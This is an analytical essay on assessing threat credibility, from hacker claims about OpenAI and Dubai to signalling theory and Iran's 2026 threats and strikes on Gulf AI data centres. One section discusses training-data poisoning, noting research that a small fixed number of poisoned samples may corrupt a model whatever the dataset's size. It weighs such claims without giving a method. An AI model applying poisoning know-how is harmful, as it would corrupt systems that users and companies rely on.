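The FBI regarded the group's best-known attacks as advertisements for its hire service, according to Krebs on Security. Selling a service gave the group a reason to exaggerate. But it also gave the group more reason to make real attacks than one that only wants attention, since customers would soon find out if the tool didn't work.

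Analysts also disagreed about who the group was. In November 2023, The CyberWire's *Anonymous Sudan claims attacks on ChatGPT and Cloudflare* called it a "Kremlin front". Peterson concluded that people based in Sudan led it, although it sometimes seemed to work with pro-Russian hackers. The mistake did not change how badly the attacks disrupted ChatGPT, but it could have distorted forecasts of what the group would do next. A Russian intelligence service might have followed the floods of traffic with break-ins, and it would have kept operating after losing two people. Anonymous Sudan went quiet after March 2024, when the authorities arrested the brothers and the FBI seized the attack tool, according to The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for 'Anonymous Sudan' attacks targeting critical infrastructure*.

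### Samples of stolen data

On 6 February 2025 a user called emirking offered more than 20 million OpenAI login codes on BreachForums, a website where criminals trade stolen data. The next day Malwarebytes said in *20 million OpenAI accounts offered for sale* (2025) that the wording of the offer suggested the codes could bypass OpenAI's login checks, which would have pointed to a serious weakness at the company.

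The security company KELA compared the 30 logins that emirking had posted as a sample with its own collection of passwords taken by infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy saved passwords from people's computers. KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn't Breached* (2025) reports that all 30 were already in the collection. They came from 14 sources, and the infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024. The seller had joined the forum a month earlier and had posted once before, also to offer infostealer data. OpenAI told SecurityWeek that it had seen no evidence of a compromise of its systems.

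The sample was probably genuine, since 23 of the 28 email addresses in it were also registered with other services. But it wasn't new, so it wasn't evidence that anyone had broken into OpenAI. The owners of those accounts were still at risk, because a stolen password may work no matter where the thief got it.

Thirty logins are a tiny share of 20 million. If emirking had picked them at random and a tenth of the full set (two million logins) had come from a break-in at OpenAI, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of seeing none of those in the sample (0.9 to the power of 30). But sellers choose their samples to impress buyers, and one who had broken into OpenAI would probably have shown something that only OpenAI held. The all-old sample is therefore stronger evidence against a break-in than a random one would be. KELA sells protection against stolen passwords and outsiders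 cannot inspect its collection, so its explanation is open to some doubt, but it fits the seller's history.

The sample also can't confirm the figure of 20 million. KELA says it collected just over 3 million compromised OpenAI accounts in all of 2024, so emirking may well have inflated the number.

Claims about Gulf governments are often harder to check. On 12 April 2026 Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, said it had attacked Dubai's courts, land department and transport authority, destroyed six petabytes (6,000 terabytes) of data and copied 149 terabytes of classified documents. When bne IntelliNews published *Iran-linked hackers claim major cyberattack on Dubai government infrastructure* (2026), nobody had independently verified these claims and Dubai's authorities had not responded publicly. Paganini (2026), in *Iran-linked group Handala claims to have breached three major UAE organizations*,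 also described the claims as unverified.

An outsider can still do a rough check. Copying 149 terabytes over a steady connection of one gigabit per second would take nearly two weeks, or less over a faster one. A patient intruder could do that, so the figure is not absurd. The group also claimed "unprecedented and widespread disruptions" to the three bodies and to life in the city. Disruption should be the easiest part to confirm, because people would notice if they could not file a court document or register the sale of a flat. The bne IntelliNews report mentions no disruption beyond what Handala claimed.

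Dubai's silence is weak evidence either way, because a government might ignore a false claim or prefer not to discuss a true one. Earlier reports had linked Handala to cyberattacks on Israeli and Gulf infrastructure, so some kind of break-in is plausible, but those reports do not support the figure of six petabytes. Handala presented the attack as a warning to governments in the region during ceasefire talks, so it stood to gain from being believed whether or not it had destroyed anything. A data-centre operator in the Gulf would be sensible to look for Iranian intruders in its own systems, but it has no good reason to accept Handala's numbers.

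### Fabricated pictures and repeated reports

Anyone with an image editor can make a screenshot of a dead website or a list of stolen files, and AI image generators can produce a convincing photograph of a burning data centre. Before treating a picture as evidence of capability, an analyst can check whether it appeared online before the supposed attack, whether the building matches the site the group named, and whether other people photographed the same scene. The best check is often to look for effects the attacker could not easily fake. In March 2026, AWS confirmed the strikes and its customers lost their services, so nobody had to rely on Iranian pictures.

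An attack may be real even if a picture of it is fake. A supporter of the attackers may have made the picture without knowing anything about the attack, or a real attacker may have faked it to make the attack look more dramatic. The safest course is to ignore the picture and judge the claim on the remaining evidence.

Press reports can make a claim look better supported than it is. teiss' *Iranian hackers destroyed 6TB of UAE government data in revenge attacks* stated Handala's claim as fact in its headline and understated the amount a thousandfold, giving six terabytes instead of six petabytes. Ten articles like this count as only one piece of evidence if they all rely on the same statement by Handala.

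### Threats to corrupt training data

A threat to corrupt a model's training data is even harder to check. In the research that Help Net Security describes, the number of poisoned samples needed barely grew with the size of the training set. If 500 samples were enough, to use a made-up figure, they would be one in 10,000 documents in a training set of 5 million, and one in 10 million in a set of 5 billion. The larger set would be no safer, and the company would have far more documents to search.

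Help Net Security calls this a low-cost method of sabotage, but the number of samples shows only how much material a saboteur would need. It does not show whether the saboteur could get that material into a particular company's training data, whether it would survive the company's filtering, or whether later training would weaken its effect. Companies seldom publish the full contents of their training data, so outsiders can rarely answer these questions about a model that people use. The kind of harm matters too, because making a chatbot produce gibberish in rare circumstances is a much smaller achievement than making it give bad medical advice to everyone.

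Campaigners might publicly urge website owners to publish corrupted text for AI companies to collect. A large number of volunteers would show that many people shared the campaign's aims, but would be poor evidence of its capability. The volunteers could not see whether any company had used their text, so even the organisers would not know whether the campaign had worked, and they might sincerely but wrongly claim to have damaged a model.

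Someone who claims to have sabotaged a company's model could support the claim by predicting exactly how the model will misbehave in a situation that nobody would otherwise try. This would be much better evidence than taking credit for a strange answer afterwards, which proves very little because chatbots make mistakes every day without being sabotaged. But an accurate prediction also shows the company what to look for, so a saboteur who has really succeeded may prefer to stay vague.

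## Intent and what makes a government's threat believable

A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but it can't show whether a leader is willing to use it. A government that is bluffing wants the target to believe it, so it will pick the words that a serious government would use. The target can therefore learn very little from the words alone.

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling studied how the United States could convince its enemies that it would go to war to defend its interests around the world. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, says his solution was for states to tie their own hands so that they could not easily back out. Schelling's best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other,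 he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. Governments can rarely go that far, since whoever orders an attack can usually cancel it, but they can make backing down more damaging to themselves.

### When a government would carry out its threat

Suppose that a government threatens to attack and the target defies it. Let *v* be what the attack itself is worth to the government, and *c* what the attack would cost it in lost equipment, retaliation and sanctions. Let *a* be the cost of being seen to back down, such as the anger of voters or the contempt of rivals. Attacking leaves the government with *v* − *c*, and backing down leaves it with −*a*. Attacking is the better choice when *v* − *c* is greater than −*a*, which is the same as:

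*v* + *a* > *c*

A government that threatens an attack with a gain of 2 and a loss of 5 would lose 3 overall by carrying it out. If it loses nothing by backing down (*a* = 0), it will back down, so the threat is a bluff. If it loses 4 by backing down, it will attack, because losing 3 is better than losing 4. The attack is no more attractive than before, and the government would have done better never to make the threat.

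A government may make such a threat because it expects the target to give in. If it would gain 10 from success and lose 3 from a failed bluff, the threat is worth making on average when the chance of success is above 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. When *a* is zero, the government loses nothing if the bluff fails, so the threat is worth making however small the chance of success. Every government that wants the concession then has a reason to threaten, so the threat carries almost no information.

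An outside analyst has to guess all these values. Suppose she is fairly sure *v* is 2 but thinks *c* could be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. If *a* is 0, the government will attack only if *c* is below 2, so the threat's credibility, meaning the chance that the government will carry it out, is 20 per cent. If *a* is 4, the government will attack if *c* is below 6, which raises the credibility to 60 per cent.

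The values can also change after a government makes a threat. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes the ultimatum Britain and France gave Egypt in October 1956, after President Nasser had nationalised the Suez Canal. Egypt had 12 hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let British and French troops in. Egypt refused, and the two countries bombed its airfields. The United States then threatened to cut Britain off from dollars when the pound was already weak, and within days the British and French agreed to a ceasefire and began to leave. They had not been bluffing, but the American threat had raised *c*, so an attack that had seemed worthwhile on 31 October no longer did on 6 November.

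### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis distinguished between signals, which a dishonest government can also send, and indices, which observers trust because the government would find them hard to fake. A restaurant's sign promising excellent food is a signal, and a full car park is an index.

An index can lose its value once people know that others are watching it. A government that knows its enemies count the vehicles outside its defence ministry at night can leave vehicles there to make it look busy. Intercepted orders and fuel deliveries to remote bases are usually better evidence than anything on a parade ground, although a careful government can stage orders and deliveries too.

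Observers may also disagree about what an index means. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) gives the example of unrest in a rival country. An official who believes that leaders start wars to distract their people from trouble at home will see riots as a warning of aggression, while a colleague who doesn't believe this will ignore them.

Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how the United States under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union's. Her evidence best supported the idea that what people pay attention to depends on their beliefs and their jobs. Political leaders relied on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, such as those from meeting the other side's leaders, and sometimes ignored actions that required real sacrifice from the other side. Intelligence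 agencies relied on the other side's weapons, which they knew best.

She studied beliefs about long-term aims rather than particular threats, and she did not test whose beliefs were correct. Still, her result is a reason to be careful with official assessments. An agency that infers intent from a count of missiles has mostly measured capability again, so multiplying intent by capability would count the same evidence twice.

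### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is one that would do a bluffer too much harm to be worth sending. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a government can send one. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would embarrass it if it later backed down. Or it can sink costs by spending money up front that it cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops.

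Tying hands works by raising *a*, the penalty for backing down. A prime minister who tells parliament that she will resign if she fails to act has lost nothing yet, but she has made backing down much worse for herself.

Sinking costs shows how much a government wants something. Suppose a government values a concession at 10 and thinks a military display would raise its chance of getting the concession from 0 to 0.3. It will spend at most 0.3 × 10 = 3 on the display. A government that values the concession at only 4 will spend at most 1.2. If the target sees a display costing 2, it can rule out the government that cares less.

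That conclusion depends on the two governments having the same chance of success. A government that values the concession at 4 but thinks it has a 0.75 chance of winning it would also spend up to 3, so high spending may only show optimism. A rich government may also hardly notice the expense.

Spending on a display also doesn't commit the government to an attack. The money is gone whether or not the government attacks, so it doesn't affect the comparison between *v* + *a* and *c*. A government might spend heavily on a display because it badly wants its enemy to stop a bombing campaign, yet gain little from destroying a data centre if the bombing continued anyway. Its spending reflects how much it values the concession, which can be far more than it values carrying out the threat. In practice, though, moving troops usually also puts them in position, which lowers the cost of attacking, and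 makes a retreat more visible.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. If a signal worked and was easy to send, bluffers would copy it until targets stopped believing it, so a signal keeps working only if sending it would do a bluffer more harm than good. But as Snyder and Borghard point out, Fearon himself acknowledged that leaders often hint at force and later back down, which the model doesn't predict.

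Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes an experiment in which high-cost signals added credibility and low-cost signals mostly did not. This supports the idea that people believe costly signals more readily. However, participants in an experiment can see what a signal costs, while a government watching a rival's troops often has to guess.

### Whether leaders pay for empty threats

Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a government that breaks its word. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that leaders who back down suffer a political penalty, known as audience costs, which grows as a public confrontation goes on. Because voters can remove a leader, he expected democracies to show more easily that they meant their threats.

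Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders avoid clear commitments to keep their options open. Voters mostly care whether a policy is sensible, not whether it matches an earlier speech, and people who worry about national honour do so even without a threat. Foreign dictators do not seem to think about threats from democracies as the theory requires.

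The Suez crisis is one of their best cases, because the ultimatum was clear and Britain did not get what it demanded. In a British poll on 1 and 2 November 1956, 44 per cent of people thought military action was wrong and 37 per cent approved of it. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. He resigned in January for health reasons, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. Critics mostly attacked him for using force and for misleading parliament about his secret dealings with Israel.

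Voters may have spared Eden because he had carried out part of the threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the half-hearted operation had fulfilled it. This is a fair answer, but the case mainly shows that voters forgive a leader for abandoning a war that many of them never wanted. After Iranian students seized American diplomats in 1979, President Carter faced growing pressure at home. By early 1980 much of the public wanted tougher action, and his approval suffered. Snyder and Borghard attribute this to anger at a weak policy rather than to a gap between his words and his actions.

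Surveys give some support to the view that the public disapproves of leaders who make empty threats. Michael Tomz asked people about imaginary leaders who made threats and did not follow through. Respondents disapproved of them, often because they had been inconsistent or had damaged their country's credibility. Snyder and Borghard object that such a survey draws attention to the broken promise, which news coverage might not do. In a similar experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, disapproval fell sharply when the president cited new information that justified backing down.

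It is also unclear whether leaders can raise the penalty for backing down when they need to. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) reports that Tomz found a larger penalty when a country backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that a president could increase it beforehand with a display of force. If so, a leader's fierce speeches may commit him to a threat less than he hopes.

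*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes continuing disputes about whether audience costs exist and how to measure them. They are hard to measure because heavy costs would deter leaders from making empty threats, so researchers would rarely observe them. The evidence probably justifies a small value for *a* when the public doesn't want the attack. When the public already wants it, a leader has other reasons to go ahead, and it is hard to say how much his earlier threat adds.

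### Whether past conduct matters

Many leaders believe that backing down once will invite further challenges. In 1956 French politicians compared Nasser to Hitler and argued that weakness over Suez would encourage rebellions in North Africa. More than half of the French people polled that September thought the crisis had a very important effect on the situation in Algeria.

The decision rule suggests why this belief may be wrong. A government that backs down shows that *c* was greater than *v* + *a* in that dispute, but all three values may differ in the next one. A country that gives way over fishing rights has not shown what it would do if someone bombed its capital. Past conduct should therefore matter most when the same government faces a similar target at a similar cost. By that test, Iran's attacks on two data centres in March are good evidence for judging its later threat to attack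 more.

Jervis also distinguished a reputation for acting from a reputation for keeping one's word. A government may always fight back when attacked but routinely fail to enforce its own ultimatums. Judging whether it will carry out a threat therefore requires knowing how often it carried out earlier ones.

When rivals keep testing a state that once backed down, it is difficult to tell why. They may remember the retreat, or the state may have been weak all along. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to study every American presidential threat or mobilisation since 1970 meant to make another state change its behaviour. Its results seriously challenge theories about reputation, tying hands and sinking costs. But the evidence comes from one unusually powerful country, whose opponents may have paid more attention to its strength than to its record.

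### What success rates can show

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) is the most useful collection of government threats. A compellent threat is meant to make the target do something, such as withdraw from a province, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from doing something. Sechser found 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. Targets complied fully in 87 of them, or 41.4 per cent.

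| Type of threat | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| With a display of force | 81 of 162 (50.0%) |
| Without a display of force | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| By a democracy | 26 of 65 (40.0%) |
| By another kind of government | 61 of 145 (42.1%) |
| By the side that spent more on its military | 59 of 163 (36.2%) |
| By the side that spent less | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |

The large difference between threats with and without a display of force fits the idea that costly signals persuade targets. But governments may also move troops mainly when they already care a great deal, and targets may have other ways of knowing how much they care. Democracies did no better than other governments, which is hard to reconcile with Fearon's argument about voters. More surprisingly, the bigger military spenders did poorly. Sechser has suggested elsewhere that a powerful challenger gives its target more reason to stand firm,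 because the target's reputation is at greater risk.

None of these figures measures how many governments meant their threats. A target that gives in never finds out whether the government would have attacked:

| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Government means it | Counts as a success, with no attack | Counts as a failure, followed by an attack |
| Government is bluffing | Counts as a success, with no attack | Counts as a failure, with no attack |

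A success rate of 41 per cent doesn't show how often governments meant their threats, because a sincere threat can fail and a bluff can work. In 1990 Saddam Hussein refused an American demand to leave Kuwait, and the United States and its allies then drove his army out. Sechser counts this threat as a failure, although the Americans plainly meant it.

Sechser kept threats that may have been insincere, because removing them would have required knowledge that nobody had at the time. He also recorded whether the challenger used force at any point, but that could include a small attack meant to add pressure. An analyst estimating credibility would need to know how often governments carried out their threats after targets refused.

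Sechser's figures are also a poor base rate for threats against AI systems. He counted only threats against states, so a threat against a company would not qualify. He also excluded deterrent threats, a category that includes warnings such as Rezaei's, which told Washington not to resume military action. The success of deterrent threats is even harder to measure, because if Washington does not attack, it may never have planned to. A success rate for these threats would still not show how many governments were bluffing.

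### What an analyst can look for

The speaker's position affects how much a government would lose by backing down. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Attorney General Robert Kennedy made the most explicit American threat to the Soviet Union in a private meeting with the Soviet ambassador. Kennedy did not command troops, but the Soviets believed he was speaking for the president, his brother. A threat from a hacking group or a friendly newspaper is easier for a government to disown, so it does little to commit the government to act. It also helps to check whether other senior officials repeat the threat or quietly soften it.

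In a democracy, the opposition's reaction is also worth watching. When Britain issued its ultimatum over Suez, the opposition Labour Party sharply criticised the use of force. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues that this made the ultimatum less believable to Nasser. According to one of Nasser's advisers, films of a huge anti-war rally in London led Nasser to drop plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla.

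An exact condition also suggests that a threat is serious. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that leaders who issued clear ultimatums almost always meant them. Pure bluffs were very rare, and leaders worded them vaguely. But serious leaders also liked vague warnings of "grave consequences", because these left them room to change course.

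Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments mean 60 out of 100 threats. Fifteen of the serious threats and one of the bluffs state exactly what will trigger an attack and what form it will take. Of these 16 precise threats, about 94 per cent are serious. Of the 84 vague threats, 45 are serious, or about 54 per cent. In this example, precision is strong evidence of intent, but vagueness lowers the estimate only slightly, from 60 per cent to 54.

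An analyst should still ask whether the target could meet the condition. In July 1914 Austria wanted an excuse for war with Serbia, so it issued an ultimatum that it hoped Serbia would refuse. The demands were exact, but trying to meet them was not a reliable way to avoid an attack.

Troop movements, cancelled leave and the evacuation of diplomats can show that a government is preparing to carry out a threat, but they are less useful signs when the target is a data centre. A state that already has drones in range or intruders inside a company's network may not need any visible preparation, so the absence of these signs is only weak evidence that it won't attack.

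Private messages help show whether a threat is serious, because a government has less reason to posture when its own public can't hear. If it threatens war on television but privately assures the other side that nothing will happen, the public threat is probably meant for voters. If it repeats the threat in private, the threat is more likely to be serious. Neither inference is safe, since a government planning a surprise attack may also send private reassurances. In 1956 Britain and France publicly told Egypt and Israel to withdraw from the Suez Canal, but they had secretly planned the crisis with Israel as a pretext for seizing it. A company that runs a data centre will rarely see private messages between governments and usually has to rely on its own government to tell it what they mean.

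These clues tend to appear together because a single decision can produce all of them. A president who has decided to attack may issue a precise ultimatum, move troops and tell allies in private. Treating these as three independent pieces of evidence would exaggerate the probability that the threat is serious, as it did in the earlier worked example.

### Signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. Governments and companies can tie their hands by publicly promising to test their models, or sink costs by building expensive test facilities. The paper adds two more kinds of signal. Installment costs fall due later, as when a state agrees to continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips. With reducible costs, the sender pays at the start but can recover some of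 the cost over time. For example, investing in models whose workings people can understand may later make those models more useful.

Most of these examples reassure other countries rather than threaten them, but an analyst can judge reassurances and threats the same way, by asking what the sender would lose if it did not mean what it said. A company loses little by breaking a promise to test a model if nobody outside the company can check the tests.

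CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. Much important AI work happens in private companies, whose aims may differ from their governments'. A rival state might see a company's large chip order as preparation for a military project when the company only wants to serve more customers. A company that moves its staff out of a threatened data centre may simply be protecting them, but the government that made the threat could conclude that its enemy is about to attack.

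Signals from the same country can also contradict one another. If ministers call for restraint while a leading company announces a more powerful model, foreign officials have to decide which signal to believe, and they may not know enough about the technology to judge how much the model matters. CSET says American statements about "democratic AI" can show a commitment to civil liberties but may also alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* raises the concern that AI itself could weaken states' ability to send and read signals of resolve.

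CSET recommends that officials practise interpreting such signals in exercises with both allies and rivals, which could reveal some misunderstandings before a crisis. Even with practice, a government that shows exactly how it could damage a rival's AI systems makes its threat more believable but also tells the rival what to repair. This is a particular problem for threats of secret sabotage.

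## Bluff, signal and intimidation in Iran's threats to Gulf data centres

Iran both threatened and attacked data centres in 2026, so an analyst can compare its officials' statements with its forces' actions. For each threat, the analyst can ask separately whether Iran would act (bluff), what it wanted others to believe (signal), and whether fear alone would serve its purpose (intimidation).

A threat can be both serious and intimidating. Iran might intend to destroy a data centre and still be pleased if the threat persuaded a bank not to finance the centre. Iran would then have what it wanted without launching a drone, and nobody would find out whether it had been bluffing.

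### The strikes and threats of March and April

The war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by two researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

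The lists of technology targets came after the strikes of 1 March, so they could not have warned anyone about them. The Iranian news agency Tasnim named the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others as "legitimate targets". Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) cites a count of 29 facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. WTOP News' *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026), a CNN report in Spanish, attributes the list to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army, and says the IRGC planned to attack the sites. The reports mention no condition attached to the threat. The strikes of 1 March made Iran's later threats easier to believe.

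On 31 March the IRGC threatened the facilities of 18 companies that it accused of supplying targeting data for the assassination of Iranians. It later described this as a warning about how it would respond to the killing of Iranians, so the threat was loosely conditional. On 2 April it said it had struck Oracle's data centre in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, and warned that American companies would be "punished much more severely" if attacks on Iran continued.

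bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) presents this as Iran following through on its threat. However, the article names all 18 companies, and Amazon is not among them. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, does put Amazon on the list. If bne IntelliNews has the right names, the attack on Oracle would count as carrying out the 31 March threat, but the attack on Amazon would belong to the earlier list of 29. Someone trying to work out how often Iran keeps its word would get a different answer depending on which list they used.

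The claim about Amazon has some support. Bahrain's interior ministry posted on 1 April that firefighters were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, and it posted about a fire again on 5 April. Neither post named the company. Morales (2026), in *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, says Amazon had moved its operations off the site since early April. The IRGC's claim to have "destroyed" the site is more doubtful, because in July it said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain again. Unless it meant different buildings, at least one of those claims was exaggerated.

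In a video on 3 April, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for Iran's central military headquarters, said that "should the US proceed with its threats concerning Iran's power plant facilities", Iran would promptly retaliate against Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and communications technology, and against similar companies in the region with American shareholders. All of them would face "complete and utter annihilation". w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) gives the fullest account of the threat.

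The video then showed satellite pictures of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. Its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and G42, an Emirati AI company. According to w.media, the pictures singled out the campus, while Zolfaghari's spoken threat covered a whole class of companies. The pictures showed that Iran knew the campus's location, which was already publicly known.

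The condition referred to Donald Trump's real threat to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane out of the Gulf, by the end of Tuesday 7 April. He called the deadline "Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day", according to eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*. A ceasefire was in place by 9 April. Soliman wrote on 22 May that the feared exchange of strikes on power plants had not happened.

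### What happened at Oracle

Dubai's government rejected the IRGC's claim about Oracle on 3 April, as The Star's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* reported. Its media office called the story "fake news". A day later the same office confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City. It called the incident minor and said nobody was hurt.

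Neither side had given an accurate picture. The IRGC claimed a hit on a data centre, but the only confirmed damage was to the outside of a building. Dubai may have been right that no Iranian weapon struck a data centre, but the phrase "fake news" implied that nothing had happened at Oracle. Both had reasons to mislead. The IRGC wanted to look as if it carried out its threats, and Dubai promotes itself to foreign companies as a safe place to work.

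The IRGC named Oracle before Dubai admitted that anything had landed on Oracle's building. Dubai has so many buildings that the IRGC is unlikely to have named the right one by chance. It had probably either aimed at Oracle or already heard about the debris, perhaps from pictures posted by people nearby. Records of the drone's or missile's path, or navigation data from the wreckage, could help show which explanation is right.

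If Iran fired at Oracle and air defences stopped the weapon, Iran was trying to carry out its 31 March threat. Anyone counting only damaged data centres would wrongly conclude that the threat was empty.

The stronger version of the story continued to circulate alongside the weaker one. eWeek stated as fact that Iranian missiles had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and listed the strike among the attacks that had disrupted banking and payments.

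### Whether the Stargate condition was met

In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. Trump declared the ceasefire over on 8 July, after attacks on tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces resumed bombing Iran. Trump also renewed his threat to hit bridges and power plants.

Iran then reported three incidents that might have met Zolfaghari's condition:

- On 17 July its energy ministry asked people in the southern provinces to use less electricity because of "attacks on power infrastructure". The New Indian Express' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026) notes that the ministry did not say whether the targets were power plants, transmission lines or something else.
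- On 19 July Iran said the United States had attacked the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, said that construction was at a very early stage and that the site had held no nuclear material when its inspectors last visited, according to Outlook India's *IAEA Investigating Reported Attack On Iran's Darkhovin Nuclear Site*.
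- On the evening of 21 July, Iranian authorities said, American missiles hit an electricity station near the Bushehr nuclear plant. A village lost power for about two hours, Anadolu Agency reported.

The American military said it was hitting military targets. *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran* (Singh, 2026) gives the military's target list for 22 July, the night after the reported Bushehr strike: maritime forces, missile and drone stores, coastal surveillance sites and air defences. The list included no power plants, but it doesn't show what American forces hit the night before.

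There is no good evidence that Washington met the condition if it is read strictly, as an American attack on a working power plant. Darkhovin had never generated electricity, and a two-hour power cut in one village sounds more like damage to a substation than to a power plant. On a looser reading, Iran could say that Washington had met the condition by attacking the electricity supply. Iran would decide which reading to use, and could choose the strict one if it wanted to avoid carrying out its threat.

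Iran did attack a data centre that month. On 21 July the IRGC said it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could verify the claim that day, according to *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026). WTOP News reported that satellite images later showed extensive damage. However, it dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, which conflicts with the other accounts. Amazon declined to comment.

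Tehran had warned of a major response if the United States attacked its nuclear sites, including unfinished ones, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA reviews Iranian nuclear site after US strike* (2026). On 20 July, a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, promised only "appropriate" action, in Press TV's *Iran will take 'appropriate' action over US attack* (2026). Iran attacked Amazon's cloud infrastructure in Bahrain the next day. Iranian media said the attack was retaliation for the US strike on Darkhovin, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026).

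A vague official warning came a day before a real attack, while a video with satellite pictures of a named campus was followed by no known attack on that campus. Two cases are far too few to refute the finding that exact ultimatums are usually serious. But a threat can be very exact about its target without committing the speaker to attack it.

### Reading a threat that nobody has carried out

If a threat's condition has not been met, the absence of an attack doesn't show whether the speaker was bluffing. Zolfaghari's threat may have been part of the reason Washington left Iran's power plants alone in April, or Washington may have had quite different reasons.

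If the threat's condition has been met and no attack has followed, that is evidence that the speaker was not serious. How strong the evidence is depends on whether a serious speaker would have attacked by now. He might be waiting for a better moment, or have tried and failed without anyone noticing. He might also have attacked something else and decided that was enough.

This can be put into a formula. Let *p* be the estimated chance, before anything happens, that the speaker is serious. Let *q* be the chance that he considers his condition met, and *d* the chance that a serious speaker whose condition was met would have visibly attacked by now. If *q* is the same for serious speakers and bluffers, Bayes' rule gives the chance that he is serious, given that no attack has happened:

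*p*(1 − *qd*) / (1 − *pqd*)

Starting from *p* = 50 per cent, the results are:

| Chance that the speaker considers the condition met | Serious speaker would have attacked by now: 50% | Serious speaker would have attacked by now: 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% | 38% |
| 100% | 33% | 17% |

People most often misread the top row, because months of calm can feel like proof that the speaker was bluffing. The middle row fits Stargate best, since nobody outside Iran's government knows whether it thinks Washington met the condition in July. The left-hand column probably fits better than the right, because Iran may have treated the attack on Amazon as its answer. The fact that Stargate hasn't been attacked should therefore lower an analyst's estimate only a little.

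A conditional threat may also expire. Zolfaghari was responding to a deadline Trump had set for that week, and he didn't say whether his warning would still apply after a ceasefire. If it had lapsed by July, *q* was zero.

### What Rezaei said, and where

In September, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some of Amazon customers' losses from the attacks were permanent. Larry Johnson's opinion piece *Iran Has Found the AI Bubble's Pressure Point* adds that Amazon told customers on 15 September that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three Emirati zones.

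On 26 November Mehr News, an Iranian state-linked agency, released an AI-generated video of drones attacking the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft. According to The Daily Jagran's *Iran Threatens US-Linked AI Hubs In Middle East* (2026), it ended with the words "Repentance or destruction? The choice is yours, America." Both headquarters are in the United States, far beyond the range of the drones Iran had used in the Gulf. The video is the clearest example of intimidation in the sequence, because it named no act that would trigger an attack and invented footage is not evidence of capability.

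CNN published its interview with Mohsen Rezaei three days later, on 29 November, and most other outlets reported it on the 30th. TASS reported that it was his first interview with a Western outlet since he became secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in August. By choosing an American broadcaster, he made sure American voters and investors would hear him. That fits a signal meant for them, but it doesn't show whether he was serious.

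Outlets disagreed about where the data centres Rezaei threatened were located. *Iran's Security Chief Threatens To Attack A.I. Data Centers*, from the American entertainment site TMZ, placed them "in the United States". TASS said they were in the region, while Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, and Yeni Şafak's *Iran threatens US data centers in Middle East* placed them in the Middle East. TMZ quoted Rezaei as saying "We will strike American economic targets", which may explain its mistake, since American targets can be outside the United States.

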